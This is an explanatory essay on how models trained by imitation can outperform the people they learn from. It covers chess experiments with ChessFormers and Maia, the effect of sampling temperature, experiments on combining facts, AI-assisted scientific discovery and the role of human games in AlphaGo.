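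Levine and colleagues also tested talkie on programming in Python, a language created about 60 years after the model's cut-off date. The model was given a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. It solved far fewer problems than a model of the same design trained on the modern web, and every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which required some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Results improved slowly as the models grew, but Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable.

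These experiments don't support the idea that present methods can turn old text into new physics, but their failures are weak evidence that it can't be done. The models are small by current standards, and their data is poor. Old books have to be scanned, and in controlled tests models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. A success would also be open to doubt, because later prefaces, footnotes and wrongly dated documents can leak the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes using artificial worlds with hidden laws instead, which would avoid these leaks. If a system succeeded in those worlds but found nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining laws might be too complex to find or too hard to test.

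## How can a chess model beat every player it learned from?

Chess is a good place to test whether a model can beat the players it imitates, because Lichess gives every player a rating. Researchers can train a model only on weak players' games and then measure how well it plays. When Zhang and colleagues did this, two of their three models played better than anyone whose games they had learned from.

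### Three models trained on weak players

The models, called ChessFormers, are transformers with 50 million parameters. (The similarly named *Chessformer*, the design behind Maia-3, is a different system.) Their training games came from about a billion played on Lichess between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. All three limits are below the average Lichess rating of 1525 that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported in 2020. They also reported that only 5% of players were below 1000.

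Zhang and colleagues rated the models by playing them against Stockfish. They first estimated the strength of Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5 from several hundred games against Maia bots on Lichess. The estimated ratings were about 1552, 1842 and 2142, with uncertainties of 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

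At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though another passage gives the 1000-capped model about 1450. Even 1450 is 450 points above its cap, and a player with that lead normally scores about 93% of the points. These two models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 never surpassed its cap.

The uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings is too small to explain a gain of 450 points. But ratings earned against programs can differ greatly from ratings earned against people. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a much stronger chess transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. The ChessFormers' ratings are therefore only a rough guide to how they would do against the people they learned from.

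### A vote on every move

Suppose that in a certain position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of three blunders 20% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and samples at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results, so the best move's probability becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or about 57%. At temperatures near zero, it finds the best move almost every time, so it plays this position better than any player it learned from.

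Zhang and colleagues compare this to a vote. They imagine Ben, who has never played chess, facing a player rated 1400 in an auditorium full of players rated 1000. The audience shouts suggestions before each of his moves, and he plays the loudest one. Most of the audience will blunder at some point in the game, but if they blunder at different points, Ben will play better than any of them. The best move doesn't need a majority. In the example above, 60% of the moves are blunders, but the best move still wins because no single blunder is as common.

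Most positions, though, never came up in the training games, so the model has to estimate what players would do there based on similar positions. Zhang and colleagues found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together in the network's internal representation, which suggests how it might generalise. However, their theory assumes that the estimates are already correct.

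The paper proves three results about when low temperatures work. Proposition 2 gives a general condition under which sampling beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold. This happens if and only if a model that always gives its most probable answer would also beat the best demonstrator. The proposition doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer is a good one.

Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who usually knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random from all the possible ones. A low temperature removes the random choices, so the model beats the demonstrator. This works even when the demonstrator is very unreliable. With 30 legal moves, a player who moves at random 90% of the time makes the best move 13% of the time (10% by choice and 3% by luck) and each other move 3% of the time.

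In Proposition 4, each of several demonstrators is perfect in one area and guesses at random in all the others. If the test covers at least two of these areas, a model at a low enough temperature beats all of them. With ten such specialists and 30 possible answers, the correct answer again has a share of 13% and each wrong one 3%. One specialist in ten is enough because the other nine spread their guesses evenly. Both proofs assume that players make mistakes in this way, but real players do not.

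The formula for temperature in these proofs also differs from the one that developers use. Zhang and colleagues apply the exponential function to the probabilities themselves:

share of answer *y* = exp(*q*ᵧ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*q*/*τ*)

Here *q*ᵧ is the model's probability for answer *y*, *τ* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the answers. In practice, software divides the logarithms of the probabilities by the temperature, which is why a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability. In the example with one good move and three blunders, this method leaves the best move at 40% at temperature 1 and raises it to more than 99% at 0.1, while the printed formula would give it 29% and 71%. This difference doesn't affect the proofs, because they depend only on the limit as the temperature approaches zero, where both formulas pick the most probable answer.

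### A few positions decide the result

Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether a low temperature improves every move a little or a few moves a lot.

The researchers took 100 games that the model trained on players rated up to 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 moves from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The average was 39.95% for the moves played and 37.80% for the sampled moves. The gain of 2.15 percentage points varied by position, with little change in many and more than 5 points in some. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook moves to a particular square. As the temperature falls, the model settles on that move.

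The model was still a mediocre player, more likely to lose than to win against the weakest of the Stockfish levels. At temperature 0.001 it chose Stockfish's top move in about 30% of positions, up from 23% at temperature 1. It improved mainly by avoiding the worst mistakes in positions where a mistake would do serious harm.

### When players make the same mistake

A vote helps only if the best move is more popular than any single blunder. Suppose instead that half the players always make the same blunder, while the other half find the best move 80% of the time and play each of two other blunders 10% of the time. In the pooled data, the shared blunder makes up 50% of the moves, the best move 40%, and the other two blunders 5% each.

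| Temperature | Best move chosen when the blunders are scattered | Best move chosen when half the players share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.1 | more than 99% | 10% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1 the model does equally well in both cases, but lowering the temperature now makes its play worse. More data from the same players would not help, because it would only give the model more evidence that the blunder is their usual choice.

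Experiments with Maia show that human players share many mistakes. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group that developed Maia with outside colleagues, reports that when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that move more than 25% of the time. In the positions where Maia predicts the mistake, choosing the model's most probable move would repeat it, so a vote could remove only the other terrible mistakes.

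CSSLab trained a separate Maia for each of nine rating bands, with 12 million games per band, and each one was best at predicting players near its own level. This surprised the group. It implies that 1100-rated players have a style of their own, with partly predictable mistakes, rather than playing good chess with random blunders mixed in. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to the Maias' predictions, players stop making only at around 1500, so a vote among players rated 1100 would choose it.

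### Why did the 1500 model fail?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not varied enough. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves a 1500 player. But a player rated 1500 also lacks some of the skill of a player rated 2000, so removing random mistakes would not be enough to reach that level.

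To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions in which players had made more than 100 recorded moves. They then measured how evenly the players' choices were spread, using the normalised entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*

In this formula, *p* is the share of players who chose each move and *n* is the number of legal moves. The entropy is 1 if players choose every move equally often and 0 if they all choose the same one. As predicted, average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

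This is weak evidence for their explanation. Entropy does not depend on which moves are good. If the four moves in the earlier examples were the only legal ones, the entropy would be 0.96 for the scattered blunders and 0.73 for the shared blunder. Swapping the percentages for the shared blunder and the best move would leave the entropy at 0.73, but the vote would then succeed. Also, the positions that occur often enough to measure are mostly openings and endgames, where stronger players may agree because they have learned the same theory. The comparison covers only three datasets, which differ in playing strength as well as in variety.

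Alternatively, the network may have been unable to play much above 1500, whatever its training data. All three models ended up near that rating. They were small, received no board position as input, and could lose by producing an illegal move.

The Maia bots, which inspired Zhang and colleagues' work, show a similar pattern. An undated Lichess profile of the bot trained on players rated 1100–1199 lists ratings of 1520 to 1576, depending on the time limit. Lichess rated the bot trained on the 1500–1599 band at about 1660, and the one trained on the 1900–1999 band at only 1686 in blitz. The bots were thus less than 200 points apart, though the players they learned from were 800 points apart. On these figures, the weakest Maia was rated about 400 points above the players it imitated, while the strongest was more than 200 points below its own. Anderson and colleagues, however, write that every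 Maia plays above the level of its training data.

They explain the gains as Zhang and colleagues do. Playing the 1100 bot, they write, is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia Chess notes that the bots play the same move every time, which is equivalent to using a near-zero temperature. But a committee of 1900-rated players shouldn't be worse than its members, so errors in the data cannot explain why the strongest bot fell short of that level. A Lichess user who tested the three networks on puzzles estimated their ratings at 1336, 1362 and 1363, which again suggests a limit in the networks. Puzzles often require looking several moves ahead, and these networks choose a move without any search.

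*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a larger, newer transformer, with 210 million parameters, on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. Over 200 games, the model beat the 1500-capped ChessFormer with 163 wins, 30 draws and 7 losses, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. Further training on games by players rated 2200 and above raised its rating from 1837 to 1890. Both the network and the data had changed, so we cannot use the match to decide between the two explanations. It is also unclear whether CHSM8 surpassed the players it learned from, because its rating comes from games against Stockfish, on a scale that does not match the Lichess one.

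So the clear cases of transcendence in chess involve weak players, and the gain shrinks or disappears as the demonstrators get stronger. The best humans may still make scattered mistakes that a vote could remove, but none of these experiments has produced a model that plays better than the best humans by only imitating human moves. Zhang and colleagues claim only that errors are removed, and a move that hardly any demonstrators would consider cannot win the vote.

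### Stronger play without search

A network that doesn't search can play far above 1500 if it learns from something better than human moves. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games but discarded the players' moves. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. During a game, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

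This model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and could not have done so by memorising positions. But it remained weaker than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation "is still beyond reach". This is not transcendence by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the model did not outperform its demonstrator, Stockfish. The model also learned from only one teacher, whose errors were probably fairly consistent, rather than from many players whose choices could be combined by majority vote.

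Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learns by self-play and uses search in training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of its networks, BT4, and describes it as playing at grandmaster level without search. In a small test, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

These results show that a network can play well above the level of the ChessFormers without search. Search still improves play considerably. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network scored 2292 when it played its most probable move and 2858 when it first ran 400 simulations of how the game might continue.

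### Knowledge behind an imitated mistake

A model that imitates humans may play a weak move even though its network contains the information needed to find a better one. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network trained on 169 million games. It takes the players' ratings as an input, so a user can set it to play like a beginner or an expert. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

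Researchers looked for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in Maia-2's internal activity. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity whether the concept was present on the board. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the beginner and expert settings. Maia-2 apparently registered the threat at both settings but did not act on it when imitating a weak player.

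Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions not used in the retraining. Without retraining, strengthening the internal features associated with the relevant concepts raised the share to 42.7%.

This suggests that retraining can correct shared errors that a lower temperature does not. However, the retraining used the correct moves as targets, which added information about which moves were good. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a higher skill setting, and Maia-2's training data included games by strong players. A model trained only on games by players rated below 1000 might not contain the same knowledge. Repeating the experiment on the ChessFormers would test this.

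### Voting outside chess

Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters at low temperatures, using questions about Wikipedia passages. The answers improved as the temperature fell. This fits the idea that a low temperature removes scattered errors, but it doesn't show transcendence, because the researchers didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

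Some of the same researchers ran a closer test in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They made up facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew only some of them. Where an expert did not know a fact, the researchers replaced part of it with a random alternative of the same type, such as one country for another. They then generated paragraphs stating the experts' beliefs, both true and false, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs.

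With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 scattered their votes over many wrong ones. The researchers made the errors independent by design, but they acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions. On such questions, a model has to give more weight to the people who know the subject, which a simple vote does not do.

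Weak-to-strong generalisation is a related effect, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a sign that models can often improve on their teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), working at OpenAI, described it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

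share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. The students consistently outperformed their supervisors. When training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping to its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks with a supervisor at GPT-2's level. Results were much worse on chess puzzles when the supervisor was far weaker than the student, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

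Denoising may account for part of this, but GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from its original training, so the weak labels mainly had to show it which task to perform. A ChessFormer, by contrast, learned only from its players' games. Burns and colleagues warn that human supervisors could be a harder case than small models. Training on human text teaches a model to predict human mistakes, so it may easily reproduce the mistakes in its labels, as Maia reproduces the blunders of weak players.

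## What does a model gain by combining many people's knowledge?

A model can outperform everyone it learned from by removing their scattered errors, which is called denoising, but this fails when most people share a mistake. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the relevant specialists would. In skill generalisation, it combines facts that no single person knows all of.

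### Learning from whoever knows the subject

The proof that a perfect copy performs at the average assumes that everyone contributes equally on every topic. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption and analyse the case of two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*(*a*, *x*) be expert *a*'s expected reward on question *x*, and let *g*(*a*|*x*) be the share of the training answers to that question that came from *a*. Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both experts:

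E[(*r*(*a*, *x*) − *r*(*b*, *x*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

Here E is the average over the test questions. The condition means that the expert who does better on a question must generally be the one who writes more about it. A perfect imitator gets the average of the two experts' rewards, weighted by their shares of the text, so its advantage over *a* on a question is *g*(*b*|*x*) × (*r*(*b*, *x*) − *r*(*a*, *x*)). To beat both experts, the imitator needs this advantage and the matching one over *b* to be positive on average. Adding the two gives the condition.

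Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor writes 80% of the medical text, a model trained on that text scores 78%, even at temperature 1. If they write equal amounts on each subject, the model scores 60%, and if each writes only 20% of the text on their own subject, it scores 42%.

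A model can meet the condition and still score lower than the best individual. If the lawyer could also answer 80% of the medical questions, the lawyer would average 85%, while the model, with the same 80% shares, would average only 83%.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection in their fictional world, which had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts about them, divided into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each simulated expert knew 1% of the facts in one set of experiments and 10% in another. A setting called *α* controlled how closely the experts kept to their own subjects:

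probability of stating a fact = *α* × (expert's accuracy in that area) + (1 − *α*)

When *α* is 1, experts never write about an area they know nothing about. When it is 0.8, the lowest value tested, they state 20% of the facts that come up in such an area and all of the facts that come up in an area they know perfectly. With enough experts, GPT-2 answered nearly every question correctly at both levels of knowledge, and its accuracy rose with *α*.

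These were favourable conditions. The experts' false beliefs were random substitutions, so denoising probably contributed to the result. The experiment also did not include the case where selection matters most, in which the non-experts all believe the same falsehood.

Cunningham uses astrology as an example of a subject on which the people who write most are wrong. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed their supposed traits, as an astrologer would. But what a model absorbs depends on more than the amount of text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which other training data supported the claims of some sources and contradicted those of others. The models absorbed more from the reliable sources.

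### Joining facts that nobody holds together

One question in Abreu and colleagues' fictional world is which award the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis received. If one expert knows only who wrote the film and another knows only which awards writers have won, neither can answer it. A model trained on both experts' texts has both facts, but no text that connects them.

In this experiment, each expert knew a single area and wrote only true statements. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-step facts, with both steps in the same expert's area, so the model could learn the form of the question. They then tested it on about 65,000 questions that crossed from one area to another.

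| Method | Accuracy on questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right type | 20% |
| Answering directly | 34% |
| Answering directly, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from failing to connect them. Accuracy increased steadily with the number of two-step examples, but the supply of these is limited by how much any one expert knows. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the intermediate step turns generalisation back into selection. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, some expert could answer the remaining question.

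One explanation for generalisation is that training favours simple solutions. Memorising *N* two-step facts requires storing *N* entries, while chaining two look-ups requires storing only the *F* single facts, plus a fixed amount *C* for the chaining. If training favours the smaller solution, the model should learn to chain when *N* ≥ *F* + *C*. In the experiment, *N* was 80,000 and *F* was at most 54,500, so the model should have learned to chain unless *C* was very large. Yet it got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, which suggests that the explanation describes real transformers only loosely.

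The test questions also specify which facts to connect, and the answers follow from statements already in the data. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery.

### Five mechanisms and four standards

Cunningham's 2023 essay lists five ways an imitator could outperform people. Three correspond closely to the taxonomy, and the table shows which of his standards of "superhuman" each could meet. The super-strong standard, which requires matching the best individual on every question, is the hardest to meet by selection or averaging.

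| Mechanism | Source of the gain | Closest mode in the taxonomy | Standards it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | People's inconsistencies average out | Denoising | Weak, medium, strong |
| Specialisation | The model answers like the relevant specialist | Selection | Weak, medium, strong |
| Interpolation | The model combines what different people know | Generalisation | Super-strong |
| Priors | The model finds a better pattern in the same observations | None | Super-strong |
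| Tacit knowledge | The model uses judgments that people make but cannot explain | None | Super-strong |

A small example from Cunningham's formal model shows how interpolation could work. The answer to every question is some combination of three unknown numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*. Suppose two people have both observed that *u* + *v* + *w* = 10. One has also observed that *u* − *v* + *w* = 4, and so knows that *v* = 3. The other has also observed that *u* + *v* − *w* = 6, and so knows that *w* = 2. Neither can work out *u* − *v* − *w*, but a model trained on both people's observations can work out that it is 0. This depends on the people writing down only what they have observed. Cunningham conjectures that if both also recorded guesses about everything else, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person had got right.

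The best evidence on priors, the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond its data, is much older than language models. Research since the 1950s, which Cunningham cites, has found that simple linear regression can beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few measurements.

People can often recognise a good picture or a persuasive text without being able to produce one. A model that has learned to predict their judgments can use this tacit knowledge to search for the output they would rate highest. OpenAI researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and raters then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham warns that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded. The method also goes beyond pure imitation, because it optimises the model's output for a high score.

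Cunningham's closest examples of a language model doing something no person can do were writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode and, in principle, translating between two languages when no living person speaks both.

### When a model knows both facts but cannot connect them

Large language models have the same difficulty as the small model in the fictional world. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled each fact and usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

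The models did better in two other conditions. When the two facts appeared in the same training document, a model could often connect them directly. When one fact was invented and the other was something the model had learned in its original training, such as who created a programming language, it answered about 20% of the questions without writing out intermediate steps. Somebody has usually already noticed that two facts in the same document are related, so the connections that would be new to people are mostly between facts in separate documents, and the models found those hardest to make.

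More recent models still have trouble combining remembered facts when they answer immediately. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The tests turned off written reasoning and used only facts that each model could recall separately. The models correctly combined two remembered facts 37–64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt contained the facts, they combined two correctly every time and three at least 94% of the time.

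One explanation is that a transformer has to find the first fact and then look up the second in a single pass through its layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch and examined how its layers recalled facts. When it learned a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers passed it on. In a two-step question, the lower layers found the intermediate entity, but the upper layers then had to look up the second fact, which they had learned to do only for facts that had served as the second step in training examples. For other facts, performance stayed near chance however long the training lasted.

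Running the intermediate result through the same layers a second time largely solved the problem in that experiment. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a model with a related design lost some of its ability to combine facts when they trained it to predict every token instead of only the answers, which is how developers train language models. Its accuracy on new two-step questions rose and then fell, although it still remembered both facts needed to answer them.

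Models are better at combining information in some other ways. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer a hidden fact from hints scattered across many training examples and state it without written reasoning, much as a reader might identify an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5. In this task, every hint supports the same conclusion, whereas a two-step question requires the model to use one fact to find another.

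### Unnoticed connections in the scientific literature

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood and clumping platelets. Another group reported that fish oil reduces both. Nobody had connected the two groups of papers before Swanson, who suggested fish oil as a treatment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the classic example of literature-based discovery. It describes the method as well suited to machines, which can search more papers than anyone can read, but warns that most possible links between concepts are scientifically meaningless.

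Current systems look for such links by retrieving papers and reasoning about them in writing, which avoids the difficulty of combining facts from memory. The best-known, Google's Co-Scientist, uses several copies of the language model Gemini to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, it helped identify existing drugs and drug combinations that acted against acute myeloid leukaemia in laboratory tests.

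Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist for three candidate treatments for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, and chose two more himself because they featured prominently in the literature. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of Co-Scientist's three types of drug reduced fibrosis in human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's choices helped, according to Google DeepMind (2026), which developed Co-Scientist. This is encouraging but very weak evidence that Co-Scientist's suggestions are better than an expert's. If two of the five candidates work and chance decides who suggested which, both will be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

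Co-Scientist also proposed an explanation that a laboratory had already confirmed but not published. The laboratory was studying how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, get into different species of bacteria. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ за дві доби знайшов відповідь, яку вчені шукали 10 років* recounts that the system's top hypothesis matched the laboratory's results: the DNA borrows the tails of viruses that infect bacteria. José Penadés, who led the research, asked Google whether the system could have seen his data, and the company said it had not. However, his group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, so part of the answer was already in the literature. The system took the next step, which is a good example of combining published knowledge, but comparing its two days with the scientists' ten years overstates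 what it did.

A simpler method can also produce ideas that survive testing. Researchers asked GPT-4 for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells. *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* reports that three of the first 12 pairs had higher synergy scores than the known combinations used as positive controls. After GPT-4 saw these results, three of its next four pairs also showed synergy. The improvement may have come from the laboratory data rather than the model's training text. The success rate of three in 12 is also hard to judge without knowing how pairs chosen by specialists would have done. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* notes that such comparisons are still rare, and that language models may reinforce existing ways of thinking.

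The number of ideas a system discards also matters. Hakken, a model that searches publications for undescribed links between genes, proteins and other molecules, generated more than 1.5 million hypotheses related to ageing. Filtering reduced these to 2,804, and biologists picked three to test. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that two received experimental support, though the effects were modest and the study has not been peer reviewed. These results are little evidence about the other 2,801 hypotheses, and the biologists' own knowledge may explain part of the success.

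These systems use models trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so their results don't show what imitation alone can do. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) also describes the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and a similar system by the non-profit FutureHouse as "largely straightforward" claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. An expert who had read the right papers could have proposed many of them. But no expert reads everything, so a system can reach a correct answer first without reasoning better than the expert.

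A case from history shows this advantage. Mark Humphries, a historian in Canada, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned album of Canadian landscapes from 1808. Inc. Russia reports that the model took 22 minutes to name a French viscount, partly on the basis of a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution. Humphries ordered the archival documents and found a diary entry in which the viscount described making one of the drawings. The footnote had been available for years, but historians of Canada had little reason to read the dissertation.

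## What did human games contribute to AlphaGo?

The contribution of human data is easier to isolate in AlphaGo than in systems like Co-Scientist, because DeepMind measured the program's parts separately and later built a successor that used no human games.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every possible sequence of moves.

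### A network that predicts human moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. The program's first part was a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. The researchers trained it for about three weeks to imitate human moves, using 28.4 million positions from games played on the KGS Go server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the server's highest ranks. On positions held back from training, the best version of the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

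That version was too slow to be useful in a match because it averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took about eight times as long as a single prediction. The network that DeepMind used in the match had an accuracy of 55.4%. The slower version won 69% of its games against that network when both picked moves without searching, but only 5% when both guided a search under the same time limit.

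Without search, the match network played fairly well. In DeepMind's internal tournament, it won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, a commercial program that had once reached 6 dan on KGS. That was the lowest rank in the training data, so the network probably played below the level of the people it imitated, unlike the chess models trained on beginners' games. The comparison is rough because the tournament may have used a different version of Crazy Stone from the one that earned the rank.

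### Self-play and the value network

The researchers then trained a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning, playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Training took one day and about 1.3 million games. The copy then won more than 80% of its games against the original. Still without search, it won 85% against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

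The value network estimated who would win from a given position. The researchers first trained it on the human games, but it memorised their results. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The 160,000 games contained millions of positions, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so there were only 160,000 results to learn from. The researchers therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After training on these positions, the network's error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

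There were too few human games for this step, but self-play could supply as many as the researchers wanted. Human data still shaped the new games, because the human-trained network chose the opening moves of each one and the network that finished it had started as a copy of that network.

### How much each part added

During play, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of possible moves into the future. At each position along the line, the search picks the move *a* with the highest value of

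*Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is proportional to *P*(*a*) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the search mostly tries moves that the policy network considers likely. As *N* grows, the second term shrinks and *Q* counts for more.

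When the line reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game that a simple policy plays to the end. This policy was also trained on human games, using 8 million positions from another server. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it took two microseconds to choose a move, compared with three milliseconds for the policy network. After searching thousands of such lines, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

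Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo with some parts removed. Each ran on a single machine with five seconds per move. A 400-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 91%, and Fan Hui is rated 2908 on this scale.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts | 1457 |
| Policy network without search | 1517 |
| Search with value network | 1655 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2077 |
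| Search with policy and value networks | 2177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Search with all three | 2890 |

Removing the policy network from the full program lowered its rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts by 713, and removing the value network by 474. These losses add up to more than the program's lead over its weakest version because the parts make one another more useful. A policy network, for instance, helps more when the program can accurately judge the positions that the suggested moves lead to.

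Every version in the tournament used human data, so the loss of 813 points doesn't measure the value of human games as a whole. The versions without the policy network replaced it with a simpler policy based on local patterns, the rollouts also imitated people, and the value network learned from games that began with human-like moves.

AlphaGo played better when its search was guided by the policy network trained on human games than by the self-play version, even though the self-play network was much stronger on its own. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If a network gives one move a 98% probability and that move has a hidden flaw, the search spends most of its time on it before trying anything else. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 40%,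 30% and 20%, the search examines all three early. This explanation fits how the search works, but the paper doesn't report a test of it.

The value network, however, worked better when its estimates were based on the self-play policy's games rather than on the human-trained policy. The 2015 program therefore used human games mainly to propose candidate moves and self-play for most of its evaluation of them.

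### AlphaGo Zero's loop

A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) explains how the system learned by playing against itself.

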